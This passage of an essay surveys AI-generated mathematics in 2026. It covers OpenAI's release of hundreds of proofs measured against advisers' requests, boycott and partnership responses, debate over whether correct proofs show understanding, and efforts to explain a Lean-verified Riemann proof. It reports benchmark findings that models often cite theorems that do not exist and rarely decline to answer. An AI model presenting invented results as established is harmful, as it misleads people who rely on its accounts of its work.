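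The model seems to have done at least as well on famous problems as on others. Leech and colleagues report that its apparent solutions include 90 of the top 500 open problems on a list ranked by AI systems. That is at least 18% of those it tried, twice the overall rate. An AI's ranking is a doubtful measure of importance and a poor guide to difficulty, and OpenAI may have spent more computing on well-known problems. But the figure is evidence against the suspicion that the release consisted mostly of obscure questions that no one had bothered to answer, as was true of many of the earlier Erdős solutions.

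### The release compared with the advice

OpenAI wrote that it had consulted AGMAI and had "drawn on" its advice. The extent varied a great deal from point to point.

| AGMAI's advice | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | OpenAI declined |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Published 15 days after announcing that it had them |
| Cite related work and write readable papers | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
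| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations, and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| Give the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Gave both for ten results |
| Name the model and estimate the cost | Described an "internal frontier model" and gave computing estimates in hours of ChatGPT Pro use |
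| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Supplied complete Lean proofs for 42%, with more to follow |
| Disclose how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave a total of about 4,000 attempted |
| Fund human understanding through existing non-profits | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, with details to follow |

OpenAI had only a week between the advice and the release, and two of the requests were hard to meet together. Searching the literature properly for 722 papers takes time, but mathematicians wanted to know at once which problems had been solved. The company put speed first, which was probably the better choice given the uncertainty it had caused on 21 September. AGMAI had anticipated the difficulty and wrote that a company should still do the best it could, even if its model could not reach a high standard.

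Lack of time is a weaker excuse for the missing prompts, because OpenAI must have had a prompt for every result, and most results needed only one. Publishing the other 362 prompts would have let mathematicians see whether each one contained a hint, such as an instruction to look for a counterexample. Leech and colleagues also object to calling the ten published summaries "reasoning traces", because a summary leaves out most of what the model tried. ChatGPT Pro hours are also an awkward unit, because readers who wanted the "estimated cost of computation" had to rely on a conversion that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

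It matters who will make the funding decisions. A conference organised by OpenAI about its own theorems would be closer to the marketing that AGMAI warned against than to the independent support AGMAI proposed. OpenAI did not make clear in its statement which of these it intended.

### OpenAI's defence of internal testing

In the same statement, OpenAI said it wanted to give scientists its most capable systems and was working to release the model that had produced the results. It argued that it must keep evaluating unreleased models on mathematics and other sciences to develop such systems faster.

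A company needs to test a model before releasing it, and mathematics is one of the better ways to do so. That justifies testing on hard mathematics, which doesn't have to include famous open problems. First Proof had shown that mathematicians can supply research questions with unpublished answers, and a company could test a model on those without solving a problem someone has spent a career on. Open problems add new theorems and publicity. OpenAI also valued the theorems for their own sake, writing that it wanted the results to push the frontier of knowledge. That is a serious reason to work on open problems, but it is separate from the need to evaluate a product.

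The file containing the quasi-Riemann proof is dated 30 September, the day after AGMAI asked companies to stop. The proof may have been found earlier and only written up that day, but OpenAI evidently didn't pause.

### Calls for a boycott and for partnership

The first and most sweeping objection came on 7 October, when the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) urged mathematicians to "discontinue their work with OpenAI". It began by noting that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". It accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring the central premise of the group's advice, and called the publication of more than 700 files at once "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power".

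Hairer had predicted that companies would use the group's name in this way. OpenAI's statement mentions AGMAI's advice near the top but omits that the advice opened with a request to stop. AHM was right to point that out. Its complaint about publishing everything together is less convincing, because AGMAI had asked for results to come out as soon as possible, and holding back most of them would have prolonged the uncertainty. AHM also rejected OpenAI's claim that the release advanced mathematics. That rejection is hard to defend for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, at least, since other researchers were building on the theorem within days.

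金融界 named Tao in its headline because he reposted the call. Tao published the statement on his blog as a guest post by AHM, and labelled it as one. He had published AGMAI's announcement the same way in September, and had also shared Hairer's defence of talking to the companies. The repost therefore shows that he wanted mathematicians to read the argument, but it isn't evidence that he supports a boycott.

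Others were delighted by the mathematics. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that the Riemann result would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report, found mathematicians divided between excitement and alarm. They worried about peer review, research culture and, most of all, graduate students about to join the profession. Human experts had worked through the quasi-Riemann proof by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

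Two weeks after the call for a boycott, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard and recommended nearly the opposite. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for "sustained partnerships" between universities, companies and government agencies, guided by the mathematical community and centred on trainees. Participants also wanted subject experts to direct the building of formal libraries, and departments to change how they hire and promote. The meeting was unlikely to endorse a boycott, since it included people from industry and devoted one of its five working groups to collaboration with AI companies. Its participants agreed with the association that people should decide the direction of mathematics, but disagreed with it about whether mathematicians could best secure that by working with the companies or by refusing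 to.

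## Whether correct proofs show understanding

By the autumn of 2026 few mathematicians doubted that AI could produce correct proofs of hard theorems. Many still doubted that this showed understanding, a word they used for three different claims. The first is that a model reasons its way to an answer instead of matching patterns in its training data. The second is that a model can choose good questions and build theories, as well as prove statements that people give it. The third is that mathematicians understand their subject better because of the result. The debate turned to these claims roughly in that order, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

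### Reworded questions and basic mistakes

In 2025 the main suspicion was that models recognised problems they had seen before. One way to test this is to reword a question or change its numbers. A model that can work out the solution should do about as well as before, while one that has only memorised it should fail. When Luong and colleagues tested models on altered olympiad problems, every model's score dropped, but four leading models still solved most of them. Those four can't have recalled the exact questions, though they may have relied on methods learned from similar ones.

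The tests in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* remove all familiar subject matter by having models write proofs in bare symbolic logic, where the theorems they know are little help. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reportedly scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, scored 6% on one set of these proofs, and o3 scored 22%. Models also often made logical errors in their proofs that they rejected when shown the same step in isolation. People make slips like this too, but the inconsistency was high even in leading models that did well on the separate tasks.

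Human graders found deeper errors on research-level problems. For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) asked mathematicians to write proof problems in their own fields. Schmitt and colleagues describe 23 of the 77 problems now in the collection as open research questions. Models can search the web and run mathematical software. Each problem's author grades the solutions without knowing which model wrote them, awards up to three points and notes the kinds of error. Graders saw a fundamental misunderstanding of a mathematical concept in 10% of the solutions. Models often cited theorems that do not exist, and they almost never declined to answer.

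Schmitt and colleagues keep adding new models, so their findings are not limited to those from 2025. GPT-5.4, the best of the ten they have graded, fully solved an estimated 49% of the problems. The 10% figure is rough and covers all ten models. When different mathematicians graded the same solution, they gave exactly the same score only 56% of the time. Even so, the results would be strange for a human, since a person who could solve half of these problems would rarely misunderstand a basic concept in the field. At least one system has since declined problems more often. Anthropic's entry declined half the problems in First Proof's October round, where giving no answer scored better than giving a wrong one.

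### What the Riemann proof rules out

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that, working with Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version for a family of related functions. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without a conventional paper. The organisations behind Lean and its main library confirmed the proof the next day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which every file compiled and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled his reaction "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis", using a common insult for language models which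 implies that they only rearrange text they have seen.

The simplest version of the pattern-matching argument, that models retrieve stored solutions, cannot explain this result, because there was no known solution to retrieve. Rewording old questions, as researchers do, only reduces the effect of leaked answers. The Riemann proof is less clear evidence of what a model can do alone, because Alpöge guided Claude for months, although he wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". OpenAI's October results are better evidence on that point, since the company said most came from a single prompt.

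A more careful version is that models only recombine known techniques. In March, Terence Tao had said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that no new kind of mathematics was necessary, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. Zador, who is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could.

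The comparison is limited because Deep Blue could list every legal move, whereas Claude and Alpöge had to find useful intermediate statements that nobody can list. They may also have found a new connection, the other possibility Tao raised. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, considers the proof too long and too rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains new ideas. Even if it doesn't, most human proofs also combine known methods, and nobody concludes from this that the mathematicians who wrote them were not reasoning.

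The objection about reliability remains the strongest. Lean rejects every invalid step, so a correct Lean file can come from a process full of mistakes. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge wrote that he "really was yoloing a lot in there" and expected most of the material to turn out unnecessary. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often Claude is right when no program checks its work, which is closer to what IMProofBench measures. It also does not settle whether the same ability extends to other subjects, and Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

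### Choosing questions and building theories

People chose the questions behind AI's best-known results. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and Erdős made the unit distance conjecture in 1946. The AI systems also received First Proof's problems as finished statements.

An experiment reported in July 2026 came closer to automating a whole paper. Ronnie Cheng had finished but not released a paper in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics. Cheng and two colleagues tried the project on Danus, an AI system with no access to the paper. By their account, Danus solved the problem and wrote an equivalent proof. In *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) takes this as a sign of a fundamental crisis for the profession. The result is strong evidence that AI can do much of the work behind an ordinary paper, but Cheng had already identified a problem worth solving and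 knew that it had a solution.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, considers theory building at least as significant as problem solving. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) gives the example of Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. Before he could prove anything, Turing had to notice that a clerk mechanically following a rulebook could become a mathematical object. A test that supplied his definition and asked for the theorems would not assess that step. The mathematician David Bessis makes a similar point about his own work in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), where he calls one of his best theorems "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right.

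A long proof does require some of this skill. OpenAI's agents solved a problem about the Euler equations on the way to Navier–Stokes, and any system that proves a hard theorem has to come up with intermediate statements. But because its goal is fixed, it can judge those statements by whether they help prove the theorem. A mathematician who starts a new theory has no such test. The lack of a test also makes the skill harder to train, since a program that checks proofs can't check whether a definition will still be useful in 20 years.

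Even an expert's forecast of how long AI will take to learn theory building is unreliable. In October 2026 Tao suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come around 2050, and Alpöge announced one about five weeks later.

### Thurston's measure of progress

By autumn, the debate was mostly about what people gain from AI proofs. Much of it goes back to a 1994 essay by the topologist William Thurston. *On proof and progress in mathematics* argues that the question of what mathematicians accomplish is best phrased as how they advance human understanding of mathematics. Bessis quotes a blunter remark of Thurston's: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

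For most of the subject's history this distinction made little practical difference. Tao explains that someone who solved a hard problem usually also developed a technique, which other people learned, taught and applied, so solved problems were a reasonable measure of progress. AI companies can now raise the number of solved problems without producing the other benefits. Tao divides the work into five stages:

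1. produce a proof;
2. check it;
3. explain it clearly;
4. have other mathematicians absorb and accept it;
5. work it into the standard theory of the field, in its most natural form.

AI and Lean have greatly sped up the first two stages, but Tao thinks that acceptance can't be rushed and that the final stage, the slowest, is the most valuable. He would not publish a result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and he regards a proof that nobody can explain as "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". He also warns that AI can make a proof too smooth, without the apologies or unusually careful lemmas that show readers of a human paper where the difficulty lies.

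De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people should be able to understand and share a proof. They point out that readers can in principle check an ordinary proof without trusting anyone. Anyone with enough computing power can also rerun the Lean check, but this shows only that the theorem is true. Kevin Buzzard, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

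"Empty" is too strong, however. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those results now hold without the condition, and many of them have ordinary proofs that people understand.

Weinreich, whose essay led to the founding of the Association for Human Mathematics, doubts that explaining AI proofs can replace finding them. He argues that mathematicians understand best what they have written up themselves, so when a machine writes a paper, they miss the understanding they would have gained by writing it. This is plausible for the author, but a theorem's other readers have always learned it from somebody else's text. Weinreich's own proposal for journals implies that readers can understand a paper as well as its author does, since it would let anyone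 who demonstrates that level of understanding claim co-ownership, even after publication.

### Credit for explanations

Others accept that AI will produce many of the proofs and want the profession to reward different work. *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (Ng, 2026), by a doctoral student at Bonn who opposes the use of these models, proposes redefining a mathematician as someone who studies how people understand mathematics. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown videos, wants universities to give credit for what he calls motivated explanations, which *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) distinguishes from proofs. A proof may open with a definition whose purpose becomes clear only later, but a motivated explanation first establishes the problem that the definition addresses. It may also begin with a wrong idea and show why it fails. Readers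 should be able to see how someone might have thought of each step. Sanderson admits that no program will ever be able to check this as Lean checks a proof.

After talks between its organisers and some of their critics, the Caltech Mathathon dropped open problems in favour of new proofs of old results, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. An organiser collected existing proofs considered hard to understand, including one that fills an entire 1963 issue of a journal, more than 250 pages. Anthropic withdrew as a sponsor of the event, by agreement with the organisers.

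### A counterexample explained within a day

The most direct reply to Thurston's followers is that people can study a correct proof after AI has found it. The Jacobian conjecture is a good example. It concerned maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point of a space with complex coordinates to another point. According to the conjecture, if such a map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, it never sends any two points to the same place.

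On 20 July 2026 Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that he credited Claude Fable with work leading to the map and the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. The counterexample is easy to check. The map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, and a short calculation shows that neighbouring points stay apart. But it is surprising that the formula works, because roughly 1,300 coefficients in that calculation could have been non-zero and all of them are zero.

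The next day Tao posted *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, building on geometric explanations that had already appeared. The main idea is to multiply polynomials:

1. A linear polynomial times a quadratic one gives a cubic. The cubic (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) can arise in three ways, because any of the three factors could be the linear one. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic.
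2. Suppose the linear factor's root differs from both roots of the quadratic. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move only slightly, so one can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor. With a rule that fixes the factors' scale, neighbouring pairs therefore give different cubics.
3. These pairs form a space with too many dimensions. Fixing one coefficient of the cubic leaves three, and for the right choice of coefficient, polynomial formulas match the remaining pairs exactly with the points of ordinary three-dimensional complex space.

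The first two steps show how a map can keep nearby points apart but still send distant points to the same place. They largely pass Sanderson's test, since a reader can see why someone might try multiplication. The third step does not pass the test. Tao verified it by calculation but wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why it works.

Weinreich objects that Tao's post was a report of AI-generated thoughts. He compares mathematicians in this position to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other, and so is sure of at least one win or two draws without understanding either game. Tao, however, wrote only that he had discussed aspects of the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations. Even if AI had supplied the whole explanation, people who read it would still understand the counterexample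 better, which is what Thurston asked for. Weinreich's comparison instead raises the question of what mathematicians would contribute if AI did the explaining too.

### Explaining 17 million lines

A three-line counterexample is about the easiest case for this reply. The Riemann proof is a much harder case, although mathematicians had an outline of it within days. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps. First, number theory gives an upper bound on certain weighted sums over the primes, throughout ranges that start as far out as one likes. Near *x*, the bound is little more than the square root of *x*. Next, analysis shows that a zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line would violate this bound. Finally, the zeros' symmetry about the line rules out any on the left. The last two steps use well-understood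 methods, so almost all the difficulty is in the first.

Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, but it reduces that inequality to 13 further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. The Lean files prove the inequality. As of 22 November, people therefore knew where the central difficulty was and that the proof overcame it, but could not yet explain that part in ordinary mathematical terms.

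The proof is somewhat less difficult than its length suggests. Alpöge first said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he had inflated the length as a joke and put it at 60,000. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version in about 76,000 lines of Lean, over 200 times shorter than the original. Their "readable" edition is four times as long as the compact one, so a shorter proof is not necessarily easier to understand. Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne discuss the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

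Experts have worked through the quasi-Riemann proof, but few AI proofs will attract that much attention. Quanta Magazine noted that this scrutiny set it apart from other recent AI proofs. OpenAI released hundreds of other papers with it, and explaining each one would take a specialist willing to spend days or months on a result that a machine had already proved.
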